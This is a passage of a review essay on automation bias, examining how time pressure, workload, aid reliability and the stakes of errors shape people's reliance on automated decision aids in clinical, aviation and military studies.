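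The students rated their workload as higher at night, so a higher workload went with less reliance on the aid. They seem to have neglected another task to be this careful, since they took longer to confirm the communication link. The researchers suggest that people who know they are tired take precautions against their own mistakes, though perhaps mainly when the job is otherwise undemanding. In such a job, a tired operator still has the few seconds needed for a check, unlike the air-defense operator with forty objects on her screen.

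### Interruptions in prescribing

Studies of prescribing software come closer to ordinary working conditions. Goddard examined automation bias among general practitioners. In 5.2 percent of cases, they switched from a correct prescription to an incorrect one after seeing advice, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMPs Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019). Rosbach and colleagues report 6 to 11 percent for similar measurements in other medical fields.

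These rates look low partly because they count every case, including those in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI system gave a right suggestion and 19.8 percent when it gave a wrong one. Because 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, this 60-point drop lowers accuracy across all 40 by only about 18 points.

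Another prescribing experiment, with 120 participants, varied the complexity of the cases and included interruptions. Incorrect software advice led participants to make commission errors in 52 to 66 percent of cases, and it increased omission errors by about 25 to 33 percent. Automation bias was strong, but neither complexity nor interruptions affected it.

The results of Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi suggest a possible reason. People who had decision support spent less of their time looking at the information needed to verify a prescription, and when the support was wrong, those who verified less made more errors. If having the software already makes people check less, an interruption may not reduce their checking much further.

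### What could explain the disagreement

Part of the conflict comes from differences in what researchers measure. Some count changed answers, some estimate how far people move toward advice, and others record how much of the evidence people examine. All three measures can change under time pressure even if a person's attitude to the aid stays the same. Measures of success may not distinguish between accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject automated advice on assigning drones to missions. Those with 12 seconds used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. The lower accuracy could come from more errors of either kind, or both.

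Comparing several measures on the same data would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The rough correction to the face-matching results suggests that a good deal of it could. But the choice of measure can't explain everything, because the sleep-loss experiment and Daly's differ in what people did as well as in how the researchers counted it.

#### The quality of the aid and the difficulty of the task

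Rice and Keller's *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* found that the aid's reliability determined whether greater dependence under pressure helped or did harm. The baggage experiments also varied the aid's reliability, but time pressure did not improve performance with either aid. Reliability therefore matters, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) reports that in Rice and Keller's earlier work, people who had enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while people under time pressure tended to comply and matched or beat it. The 2013 experiment varied both the time pressure and how hard the targets were to find. Following the aid under pressure helped more when the targets were hard to find.

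This makes sense because a hurried person can still spot an obvious target but may need help with a hidden one. It could also explain why the baggage screeners in Rieger and colleagues' study, who found the task fairly easy, showed no extra dependence on the automation. Similarly, in the first version of Hua and colleagues' experiment, participants matched the faces so well unaided that the effects of time pressure, though in the expected direction, were not statistically significant.

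The severity of the time limit may also matter, as Rieger and colleagues propose, but how severe a limit is depends on how long the task normally takes. People usually take five or six seconds to match a pair of faces when nobody hurries them, so only the two-second condition in the face-matching experiment gave them much less time than they would normally use. Five seconds might be ample for one X-ray image and far too little for another. To compare experiments fairly, researchers would need to express each limit as a share of the time people take without one.

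#### The order of advice

Rieger and Manzey's baggage experiments suggest that advice protects hurried people better when it comes after their own judgment. The face-matching results fit this, but everyone in that experiment saw the advice second, so it offers no comparison. The pathology results fit less well. Participants could see the AI estimate while they judged the image, yet the countdown still seemed to raise their average error less with the AI system (by about half a point) than without it (by 1.7 points), though that difference could have been due to chance. The order of advice is therefore still a promising explanation, but testing it requires a single experiment in which some people see the advice first, others see it second, and both groups work with and without a tight time limit.

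Such an experiment would have to account for the different amounts of work the two orders require. A person who must record her own answer first cannot accept the advice without looking at the evidence. If she has only five seconds for each object, she may fall behind.

#### Competing tasks and the cost of checking

Most of the experiments in this section gave people one task and a countdown. While the countdown runs, a participant has nothing else to do, so examining the image takes no time away from other work. Unlike competing tasks, a countdown does not raise v, the value of her attention elsewhere, in the inequality pL > vt, though it may make a full check impossible. That could be why Daly found greater reliance under load while several countdown experiments found little or no increase.

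Rosbach and colleagues similarly note, about their own study, that time pressure in a pathology laboratory usually comes from the number of cases, not from a fixed countdown. A pathologist with a hundred slides waiting decides how long to spend on each, and she may cut back on checking long before a time limit would require it.

The evidence that competing tasks matter comes mainly from studies of monitoring, such as those supporting the attention account in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. The evidence is more mixed for decisions about whether to accept advice. Interruptions made no difference in the prescribing experiment, and the sleep-deprived students checked more even though they had two other tasks. However, an interruption may only pause the main task, and the students could neglect their side tasks with little consequence.

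How hard it is to check the automation may explain part of this. In the sleep-loss experiment, participants could get a reading with one click. Rosbach and colleagues mention that automation bias also occurs when people have a single task, which suggests that the difficulty of verifying an answer may contribute on its own. Testing this explanation would require varying both the number of tasks and the time a check takes in the same study. Without such a test, the explanation is only plausible, because the experiments differ in many other ways.

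#### Announced and experienced unreliability

Daly's participants read that the software had become less reliable but never saw it fail. In other experiments, people discover an aid's errors or are given a figure for its accuracy in advance. People under pressure could behave differently in these situations, because a busy person has to recall a written warning but may find it hard to forget a mistake she has just watched the system make.

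To study how such experience builds up, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalyzed data from 240 students who had classified ships with an automated aid in three earlier experiments. After each ship, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right about the next one. In most conditions, the aid's reliability changed without warning. In one, it switched between 95 and 55 percent every 40 ships. The students' estimates moved toward the true level but lagged behind it and did not fully reach it. The aid's most recent answer strongly influenced their estimates.

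One of the learning models that Strickland and colleagues compare, called the delta rule, gives a simple picture of this lag:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate).

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the person learns. Suppose that α is 0.1, that an operator correctly estimates that her aid is right 95 percent of the time, and that its reliability then falls to 55 percent. After ten more objects her estimate will be about 69 percent on average, and after twenty about 60 percent. Meanwhile she will rely on the aid more than its reliability warrants, even if she has plenty of time. A higher α would let her catch up sooner but would also make her overreact to a single mistake.

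The rule works only if the operator learns the outcomes. An overloaded operator who accepts a label and moves on may never find out that it was wrong, so her estimate of the system's reliability doesn't change. If this happens, overload makes people rely on a faulty system by keeping them from discovering the fault. They would need a different remedy from operators who know about the fault but have no time to act on it. The ship experiments do not test this possibility, because they gave everyone feedback after each object and did not vary time pressure.

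The mammogram experiment shows how strongly a good start can mislead people. The first ten suggestions were always correct, so the system seemed credible before the wrong ones began. Even the very experienced radiologists were then correct 82.3 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. The explanation that a warning about unreliability affects people differently from experience of it is still conjecture, because the existing comparison is between separate experiments with different tasks. A direct test would warn some people that the system is unreliable, let others see its errors, and then put both groups under load.

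#### The form of the advice

Most of the aids in these experiments gave a label, a number or a colored signal. Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may sound more certain than it should. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that such prose makes automation bias more likely, but the studies it identified had not tested this directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized study in which physicians who used a language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong.

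Time pressure could make physicians rely more or less on automated advice. A hurried physician may read only the conclusion and accept it, or she may find a long answer too slow to use and rely on her own judgment. An experimenter could distinguish these effects by giving physicians the same right and wrong advice as a short label or a full explanation, under generous and tight time limits, and recording what they read as well as what they decide.

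## The view that relying more under load is often reasonable

According to a third view, a person who relies more on automation when she is overloaded may be using scarce attention well. Her own judgment gets worse when she hurries, so when she is busy, an aid that she would rightly overrule on a quiet day can be a better guide than her own quick glance. She can reasonably rely on an aid she doesn't trust much if it is right more often than she is in the time she has.

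### When the aid is the better guess

Suppose the air-defense operator classifies 90 percent of objects correctly when she has nine seconds for each, but only 65 percent when she has four and a half. Her aid is right 75 percent of the time. With nine seconds she should use her own judgment, but with four and a half she would do better to follow the aid. (The time limits come from Rieger and Manzey's baggage experiments, but the percentages are invented.)

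If her mistakes are independent of the aid's, the aid is right in 25 percent of their disagreements when she has nine seconds and in about 62 percent when she has half that time. A rational person who knew only the two answers and these percentages would always keep her own answer with nine seconds and always take the aid's with half that time. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the ideal reliance level jumps from 0 to 1, even though the aid is no better than before.

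The operator can do better still by dividing her time unevenly. The table shows three ways to handle 100 objects in 450 seconds, assuming that accepting a label takes no time.

| Plan | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Judge every object for 4.5 seconds | 65 |
| Accept every label | 75 |
| Judge 50 objects for 9 seconds each and accept the other 50 labels | 82.5 |

Under the best of these plans, she accepts 50 labels unchecked from an aid she knows is wrong a quarter of the time. The heavily loaded participants in Daly's experiment who accepted 62 percent of the recommendations despite the warning may have made a similar trade-off.

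*Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) describes an older example from a simulated pasteurization plant. Participants turned to low-reliability automation when faults or other conditions became too much for them to manage by hand. Manual control had become worse, which made the automation useful.

In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) studied people who could take an algorithm's advice while serving a line of simulated customers. Participants were more willing to use the advice when customers arrived faster and when the algorithm was better. Compared with people who had no algorithm, those with the better algorithm made better recommendations and those with the worse one made slightly worse recommendations. Only participants with both a high load and the better algorithm worked faster than people without an algorithm, although everyone would have gained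 from working faster. The University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* reports that the study had roughly 400 participants and that they were reluctant to use the algorithm to make fast decisions.

People often rely too little on good aids to begin with, so pressure may bring their reliance closer to the right level. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants had an aid that was sensitive enough to be right about 93 percent of the time and displayed its level of certainty. They still used it so inefficiently that they gained much less from it than people gain from working with another person. Seeing advice before deciding may also save time. In an experiment in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, if they saw the AI system's recommendation before making their own decision.

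People can reasonably rely on a machine and still think harder than they would without it. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, model a person with limited attention who receives a machine's input before deciding how much effort to make. According to the 2020 working paper on the model, accurate input can increase the person's effort, and this happens when time pressure or multitasking limits her most. This may be because an overloaded person without help gives up and guesses, while a good hint leaves her with a question she has time to answer.

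### Gains, losses and the option of declining

Comparing the operator's accuracy with the aid's is enough only if she must choose one of the two answers and all mistakes are equally bad. Let a be the chance that the aid is right, G the gain from a right action, L the loss from a wrong one, and B the value of the best alternative. Following the aid makes sense when

aG − (1 − a)L > B.

An operator who doesn't follow the aid may use her own judgment, check further or decline to act. Suppose that the aid is right 85 percent of the time (a = 0.85), that a right action gains 1 and that a wrong one loses 10, as it might if the aid recommends firing and a mistake could kill civilians. The expected value of following the aid is 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65, so declining to act, which has a value of 0, is better. With these stakes, following the aid is better than declining to act only if the aid is right more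 than 10 times out of 11 (about 91 percent).

Acting on the operator's own hurried judgment is even worse, with an expected value of −2.85 if she is right 65 percent of the time. The defense of reliance fails here even though the aid is clearly a better judge than she is. Being overloaded gives her a reason to prefer the aid's answer to her own, but not a reason to act on either.

Declining a recommendation can have a negative expected value. If a missile may be approaching and holding fire has an expected value of −2, then firing is the better choice at −0.65. Software can also make declining harder by acting automatically unless someone objects in time, so an overloaded operator has to find time to decline but can accept by doing nothing.

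The rule must also use the accuracy of the particular output. For an alert, this is the share of alerts that are true, which was only about one in 27 in the earlier example with rare weapons.

People do not seem to follow the rule closely. They should become more reluctant to act on unverified advice as L rises, but in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants facing higher stakes took longer to decide and tended to defer more often to the AI system when it was wrong. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Research summarized in *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that making verification more worthwhile can reduce over-reliance, which is some evidence that people do weigh whether checking is worth the effort.

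### When an aid is worse than none

In a 2007 synthesis of earlier experiments, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon found that unreliable aids can make people worse off, even though people could in principle avoid this by ignoring them. They also estimated how unreliable an aid has to be before this happens. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) describe the method in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

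Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance from 16 studies. In all of them, participants could see the raw data and had either experienced the aid's errors or learned that it was imperfect. A comparison scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons from studies with several levels of reliability scored 2 or −2. Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aids' reliability. The line crossed zero at 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 63 to 77. Below that level, an aid was more likely to worsen performance than improve it.

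Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, nine of which Wickens and Dixon had also used. Instead of scoring statistical significance, they measured the size of each effect in standard deviations (d) and obtained

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64.

This line crosses zero at 65 percent, close to the earlier estimate, but the confidence interval runs from 39 to 72 percent. Reliability accounted for only 24 percent of the variation in the effects. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did harm, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossing point.

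The result also depends on what counts as a correct answer. Rein and colleagues examined software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. Its reliability was above the confidence interval when they gave it credit for every pair of aircraft in their data that it had rightly left unflagged, and below the interval when they didn't. A figure such as 70 percent is therefore a rough warning about poor aids. An operator can't decide from it alone whether to follow a particular recommendation, because it leaves out the stakes and what she could do instead.

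#### Drone control under high workload

Dixon and Wickens's *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006) was one of the two studies that found harm. In two experiments, 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots, flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched gauges for system failures. An automated alert was meant to help them with the gauges. In the figures Rein and colleagues extracted, an aid that was right 64 percent of the time made performance worse in all four comparisons, by between 0.42 and 0.78 standard deviations, and two of these effects were statistically significant. With an 80 percent reliable aid, the effects were smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

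With the less reliable aids, false alarms were associated with poorer detection of system failures, while missed failures were associated with poorer performance on the other tasks. A follow-up experiment by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, helps to explain this difference. They divided 39 student pilots into four groups and tracked their eye movements. Some of the failures occurred while the pilots were busy inspecting a target.

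| Alert | Failures detected, low workload | Failures detected, high workload | Response time, high workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92% | 11.5 seconds |
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 4.8 seconds |
| 60% reliable, mostly false alarms | 100% | 42% | 23.3 seconds |
| 60% reliable, mostly misses | 100% | 58% | 14.8 seconds |

Even the poor aids sped up responses without harming detection when workload was low. But under high workload, when the argument for relying on automation should be strongest, pilots with a poor aid did much worse than pilots without one.

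But the pilots who heard many false alarms did poorly because they relied on their alert too little, not because they followed bad advice. The alert sounded for nearly every real failure, so they would have caught most failures by responding each time. They could not ignore it, but they took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert and then spent about another seven seconds checking. Pilots whose alert was always right took 4.5 seconds to look. The pilots whose alert often missed failures watched the gauges 19 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for pilots with no alert, but this did not help them detect more failures.

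The argument for relying on an aid under load assumes that the aid saves attention, but the results of *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006) suggest that a poor aid can use it up. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students steer with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. One group's aid was right 60 percent of the time and gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials. Its users went along with 93 percent of the true alarms but only 35 percent of the false ones, so they distinguished between them fairly well. They were still worse at detecting failures than students without an aid.

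*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) cites evidence that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75 percent reliable, even if they would do better to ignore it. In the paper's own experiments with collision alerts, more false alarms made pilots comply less, but their performance on the other task improved. The harm from a poor aid therefore depends on how much work each alert creates as well as how often the aid is wrong.

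### Advisor or trigger

A person who accepts an aid's answer may have weighed the advice against the evidence, or the advice may have triggered her response almost by itself. A 2023 study of air traffic control, *Automated decision aids*, used a mathematical model to distinguish these two processes. Participants judged whether aircraft were on course for a conflict, either alone or with an aid that was right 75 or 95 percent of the time.

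In the model, evidence for "conflict" and evidence for "no conflict" build up separately, and the person gives whichever answer reaches its threshold first. If the aid acts as a trigger, its advice adds directly to one of the totals. If it acts as an advisor, it influences how the person processes the information on the display, but its advice does not itself count as evidence.

A simplified example shows why automated advice is attractive to someone in a hurry. Suppose an operator responds once the evidence for either answer reaches nine units, and the display supplies one unit per second for the right answer. With the display alone, she responds after nine seconds. If correct advice adds another unit per second, she responds after four and a half. Wrong advice adds to the wrong answer's total instead, and if it adds more than one unit per second, that total reaches nine first and she gives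 the wrong answer.

Participants used the 75 percent aid mainly as an advisor and the 95 percent aid more as a trigger. Those who trusted an aid more tended to let it influence their decisions more directly. When participants answered correctly despite wrong advice, they took longer than people who had no aid, so resisting the advice took time.

This supports the view that people adjust their reliance sensibly, since they gave the better aid more control. But the comparison was between levels of reliability, not load. An overloaded operator might start to use a 75 percent reliable aid as a trigger because she has no time to do anything else. That might be her best option when choosing between two answers that would be equally harmful if wrong, but it would be dangerous in the example where a mistake loses ten times what a right action gains.

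### Errors in the hardest cases

An aid that is 75 percent accurate on average may be much more accurate on some cases than on others. Suppose that 60 of the operator's 100 objects are easy and 40 are hard. The aid correctly labels 95 percent of the easy ones and 45 percent of the hard ones, which gives 75 correct labels. With nine seconds for each object, the operator also labels 95 percent of the easy ones correctly, but she gets 82.5 percent of the hard ones right.

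She has time to examine 50 objects. If she chooses them at random, she and the aid together will make 82.5 correct decisions on average, as before. If she examines all 40 hard objects and 10 easy ones, the average is 90. If she examines only easy ones and leaves the hard ones to the aid, the average is 75, the same as if she accepted every label. So whether her reliance is reasonable depends on which labels she accepts as well as how many.

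A busy operator may choose badly which labels to check. Difficult objects take longer to judge, which makes it tempting to let the software decide. Her own doubts may not help her tell good labels from bad, just as participants' doubts did not help them judge the aid's answers in Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment. An aid that accurately showed its own uncertainty would help her choose.

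### Reliability that changes unnoticed

An operator estimates an aid's reliability from experience, and the aid may have become worse since then. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, report the argument that people adapt sensibly when they check an aid less after it has proved reliable. They add that this habit can lead people to accept the aid's rare mistakes uncritically. In their own experiment, 193 people assigned drones and other uncrewed vehicles to missions with an aid that was right 65 or 90 percent of the time. Showing more of the aid's reasoning stopped people from rejecting too much of the less reliable aid's good advice but did not reduce their acceptance of the more reliable aid's bad advice.

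If following an aid gains 1 when it is right and loses 10 when it is wrong, an aid that is right 95 percent of the time is worth following, because each action has an expected value of 0.45. If its reliability falls to 85 percent, the expected value becomes −0.65.

A few spot checks may not reveal that the aid has become less reliable. If an operator checks ten recommendations after the fall in reliability, she has about a one in five chance of finding no errors. If reliability had stayed at 95 percent, she would still have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one. She would need many more checks to tell the two conditions apart, and she has little time for them when she is busiest. Someone else could test the aid regularly and tell operators when it gets worse.

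### The loss of an independent check

If an operator follows the aid because it is more accurate than she is, she stops catching its mistakes. Her judgment can be useful even when it is less accurate than the aid's, as the example with a gain of 1 and a loss of 10 shows. The table assumes 100 two-choice cases, an aid that is right 85 percent of the time, and an operator whose mistakes are independent of the aid's.

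| Policy | Right actions | Wrong actions | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every recommendation | 85 | 15 | −65 |
| Act only if the hurried operator (65% accurate) agrees | 55.25 | 5.25 | +2.75 |
| Act only if the unhurried operator (90% accurate) agrees | 76.5 | 1.5 | +61.5 |

The hurried operator is a much worse judge than the aid, but requiring her agreement turns a large loss into a small gain. If she approves everything because she thinks the aid is probably right, the total goes back to −65. This is the same mistake as throwing away a second medical test because the first is more accurate.

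The benefit depends on her mistakes being independent of the aid's. Suppose the unhurried operator is wrong in ten cases, all among the 15 that the aid gets wrong. She would then approve 85 right actions and ten wrong ones, for a total of −15. Her mistakes may overlap with the aid's in a similar way if she sees its advice first and it shapes how she reads the evidence.

A person's decisions can also get worse when she stops checking, even if her reasons for stopping make sense to her. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a rational person who receives AI advice and then decides how much more information to gather, when gathering it takes time or effort. The advice can lower the average quality of her decisions if the world has three possible states, but never if it has only two, such as hostile or harmless.

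Chen and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose patient may be at low risk, severely ill or unable to take the treatment safely. Without advice, the doctor would investigate before choosing. Advice can make her confident enough to skip the investigation, even though investigating would have improved her decisions on average. With four possible states, advice can also draw attention away from the distinctions that matter most. Chen and colleagues leave the burden of gathering information out of their measure of decision quality because the decision-maker often bears it privately. Skipping a check may therefore be reasonable for an overloaded operator but bad for the people her decision affects.

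An organization can change this calculation by giving the operator more time. In the table, increasing the time per case from 4.5 to 9 seconds raises the total value by 58.75 and takes another 450 seconds. The extra time is worth it unless she could gain more than about 0.13 in value per second doing something else.

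## What studies of military operators and human-machine teams report

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or other civilians working on tasks they had only just learned. Military operators train to handle several tasks at once, so they may still have time to check their software under a load that would overwhelm a student. Training could also make them check less if it teaches them to use a system routinely. Daly's participants were mostly officers, but none had ever done the job they simulated. A few later studies have tested trained personnel with automation, while others have given civilians military tasks.

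### Army aviators with four tasks

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 active-duty aviators at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. The aviators had about 2,200 flight hours on average. In a computer simulation, they had to monitor systems, handle communications, track a target and manage resources at the same time.

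Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, with automation available for every task. Aviators could switch it on unprompted, which the researchers call delegation. They could also switch it on in response to a prompt that appeared if their performance dropped below a set level, which the researchers call compliance. Reliance was measured as the time the automation stayed on. The automation was 70 percent reliable in two trials and 90 percent in the other two. Difficulty varied within each trial in one of two patterns, 3-9-6-9-3 or 9-3-9-6-9, where higher numbers mean harder periods.

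The aviators used the automation about as much when it was 70 percent reliable as when it was 90 percent reliable, and the order of easy and hard periods made no detectable difference to how much they used it. Task scores were about one point higher for every additional 10 percent of the time that the automation was on, but the aviators did not feel less busy. Those who generally trusted automation more also expressed more trust after the trials, but neither measure of trust predicted whether they switched the automation on or how long they used it.

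Whether the aviators delegated a task depended on the kind of task. The 17 aviators each completed four trials, so they had 68 opportunities in total to delegate each task.

| Task | Times delegated (of 68) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resource management | 59 | 87% |
| Target tracking | 51 | 75% |
| Communications | 25 | 37% |
| System monitoring | 24 | 35% |

Compliance did not vary detectably with the task, but aviators were more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was higher. The average workload rating was 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not.

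#### What each view can claim

The compliance results support the view that overload makes people rely on automation whether or not they trust it. Busier aviators accepted more prompts, and their trust in the automation made no detectable difference. But Ranes and colleagues did not show that any aviators distrusted the automation and used it anyway. Trust could also fail to predict use if nearly all the aviators trusted the automation enough to use it.

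The delegation results fit the view that the effect depends on the task. When they could choose, the aviators mostly delegated the two tasks that needed continuous attention. An experimenter would conclude that the task determines reliance if they recorded only delegation, but that workload does if they recorded only compliance.

The higher scores fit the view that relying on automation under load is often reasonable. An aviator with four tasks may do better overall by handing two to the automation, even if it performs each a little worse than she would with her full attention.

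It is less clear that the aviators adjusted their reliance to the automation's quality. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators may have considered both versions good enough. Using both equally would be sensible if each did better than a person with four tasks could. But 70 percent is also the reliability at which Wickens and Dixon estimated that aids stop helping on average. The study does not report separately how much each version improved the scores.

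The aviators may not have noticed the difference in reliability. The researchers varied reliability by changing how quickly the automation responded and how closely it had to keep to its performance limits. Slow or imprecise responses may be harder to recognize as faults than false alarms or wrong labels, especially in five minutes. The study does not report a comparison of trust ratings after the two kinds of trial, which would have helped show whether the aviators noticed.

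#### What 17 aviators cannot show

The aviators probably spent little time overloaded. Their workload ratings of 16 and 21 are low on a scale that runs to 80 in the study's chart. The two patterns of difficulty were also a weak test of load, because both mixed easy and hard periods. If the periods were equally long, the average difficulty was 6 in one pattern and 7.2 in the other. Comparing whole trials cannot show whether aviators used the automation more during the hard periods.

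The association between workload and compliance does not show which caused the other. Busy aviators may accept a prompt to save effort, but switching on automation also gives them something else to watch. The prompts appeared only when aviators were already doing poorly, so the results are little evidence of how they would respond to an alert while coping well.

A similar problem affects the finding that automation did not reduce felt workload. Ranes and colleagues suspect that the aviators kept monitoring the automation, which would use up the attention it saved. But the aviators may also have used it most when the tasks were hardest, in which case it could have made those periods easier without making them feel easier than the rest. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to control when the automation was on instead of letting the aviators choose.

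The small sample matters most where the researchers found no effect. With 17 people, a simple correlation between trust and use must reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. A correlation as strong as the one in Daly's experiment (0.68) would probably have shown up, but a true correlation of 0.3 would go undetected about four times in five. These figures are only a rough guide because the researchers used more elaborate models with repeated measurements. The study is good evidence against a very close link between trust and use in this task, but it does not show that trust is irrelevant.

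The study also does not show whether training protects people from relying on automation too much, because it had no novices for comparison. Among the aviators, neither age nor flight hours predicted the task score. Imperfect automation also impaired skilled professionals in an earlier study of air traffic controllers, *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007). The controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than with none, but their detection got significantly worse when the automation was imperfect. They also felt more confident about working without automation after using the imperfect version, which suggests that they noticed its faults.

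### Handing tasks to a simulated partner

*Task Handoff Between Humans and Automation* (Brown, Folger and colleagues, 2021) reports a Naval Postgraduate School study of whether more capable automation would lead people to hand over more work and feel less busy. The 20 participants were military officers and civilian employees of the school. Each directed fire trucks and water trucks against a simulated forest fire and could type orders to what seemed to be an automated agent but was actually a member of the research team in another room, following a script.

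The participants fought three ten-minute fires. In the first, the agent could refill only one truck per order. In the second, it could refill two and warned the participant when a truck was low on water. In the third, it could refill three and asked permission to continue. Every minute, participants rated their workload from 1 to 100.

They sent about the same number of messages in each scenario (a median of 14 in the first and 15 in the other two), but the median number of tasks they handed over rose from 14 in the first to 20.5 in the third. Most of the increase came when they could include two tasks in a message instead of one, and allowing a third made no significant difference. People delegated more when delegating took less effort per task. This fits the explanation that Daly's participants used the software's recommendations because accepting one took a single click.

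Giving the agent more tasks did not reliably reduce workload. All participants used the three versions of the agent in the same order, so they had more practice by the time they used the most capable one. Practice and better automation should both have made the work easier, yet the second ten participants' workload ratings did not differ significantly among the three scenarios.

The first ten participants' workload ratings fell for a reason the researchers had not planned. Three minutes into the scenario, a second fire broke out, and the agent reported it in a chat window that gave no sound or visual signal. Six of the ten participants missed the message, thought they had nearly finished, and reported a low workload while the second fire burned. For the other ten participants, the experimenter pointed out the chat window after five minutes if they had not noticed the message.

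A low workload rating can therefore mean that a person has lost track of the situation. Someone who has missed half of her work may report the same workload as someone who has finished it, so studies that use these ratings to decide who was overloaded need to compare them with what each person had to do and whether she did it.

The agent had correctly reported the fire that was missed, so this was not the usual kind of omission error. An agent that always reports problems is of little use to an overloaded operator if its reports appear where she is not looking. The study provides less evidence about unreliable automation, because Brown and colleagues did not vary how often the agent was wrong.

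### Explanations and complacency

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues examined whether people accept fewer wrong recommendations when software explains its reasons. They ran two experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory, each with 60 students and local residents. Participants supervised a convoy of one crewed vehicle, a drone and a ground robot moving through a simulated city.

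In each of three missions, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested six detours around possible dangers. Four of the six suggestions were right. Participants had to use updates from their commander to recognize the other two as wrong, since an update could show that a danger on the original route had cleared. Messages arrived about every 30 seconds, and some were for other units. Participants also watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions about the situation.

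In each experiment, one group saw only the agent's suggestion, a second also saw the reason for it, and a third saw the reason and the age of the information behind it. In the first experiment, the map showed possible dangers only on the current route. In the second, it also showed them on the detour, and the agent's explanations were longer. The table gives group averages. The numbers of correct suggestions rejected in the second experiment are calculated from the other averages.

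| Experiment and group | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 | 7.6 |
| First, with reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| First, with reason and age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 | 8.1 |
| Second, suggestion only | 1.00 | about 3.8 | 13.2 | 10.9 |
| Second, with reason | 0.90 | about 3.8 | 13.3 | 12.5 |
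| Second, with reason and age | 1.50 | about 3.1 | 13.4 | 12.5 |

Without an explanation, participants in the first experiment accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions. An explanation reduced this to about one in five without making them much more likely to reject good suggestions. It also didn't slow their decisions, so it would be valuable to a busy operator.

Adding the age of the information undid most of this benefit. Wright and colleagues had expected too much information to overwhelm people, but their measurements do not show this. Overall workload ratings did not differ significantly among the three groups, and neither did pupil size or eye movements, which the researchers recorded for some participants. The third group reported less time pressure than the second, but this could be due to chance because the researchers tested several parts of the workload rating. Their later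 explanation, that the age of a report made the situation ambiguous, is more plausible. A participant who reads that a warning is six hours old may not know whether to discount it.

The group that saw only the agent's reasons accepted fewer wrong suggestions than the group that also saw the age of the information, and trusted the agent less (54.4 against 61.6 on a scale from 12 to 84). People who understood the agent's reasons may have become more critical of it. Designers who judge an explanation by how much it raises trust could therefore choose one that leads people to accept more wrong suggestions.

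In the second experiment, explanations did not significantly change how many wrong suggestions people accepted. Participants in every group accepted few of them, presumably because the map gave them more information to judge the agent by. But they also rejected at least about three times as many right suggestions as people in the first experiment, and made fewer correct decisions overall. Comparing two routes was harder than judging one, which may account for some of these errors. More information can make people rely less on an agent without helping them tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

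Wright and colleagues treat accepting a wrong suggestion as complacent behavior, but a participant could also accept one after checking carefully and misreading the situation. The researchers used decision times to separate the two, because they expected complacent people to decide quickly. But in the first experiment, the group that made the fewest errors also spent the least time on them, so the times are hard to interpret.

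Accepting a wrong suggestion also had mild consequences in the first experiment, because the instructions stated that the detour was at least as safe as the original route. In the inequality pL > vt, L was therefore small, and participants had little reason to spend time on a check. They might have been more careful if the detour could have led into an ambush.

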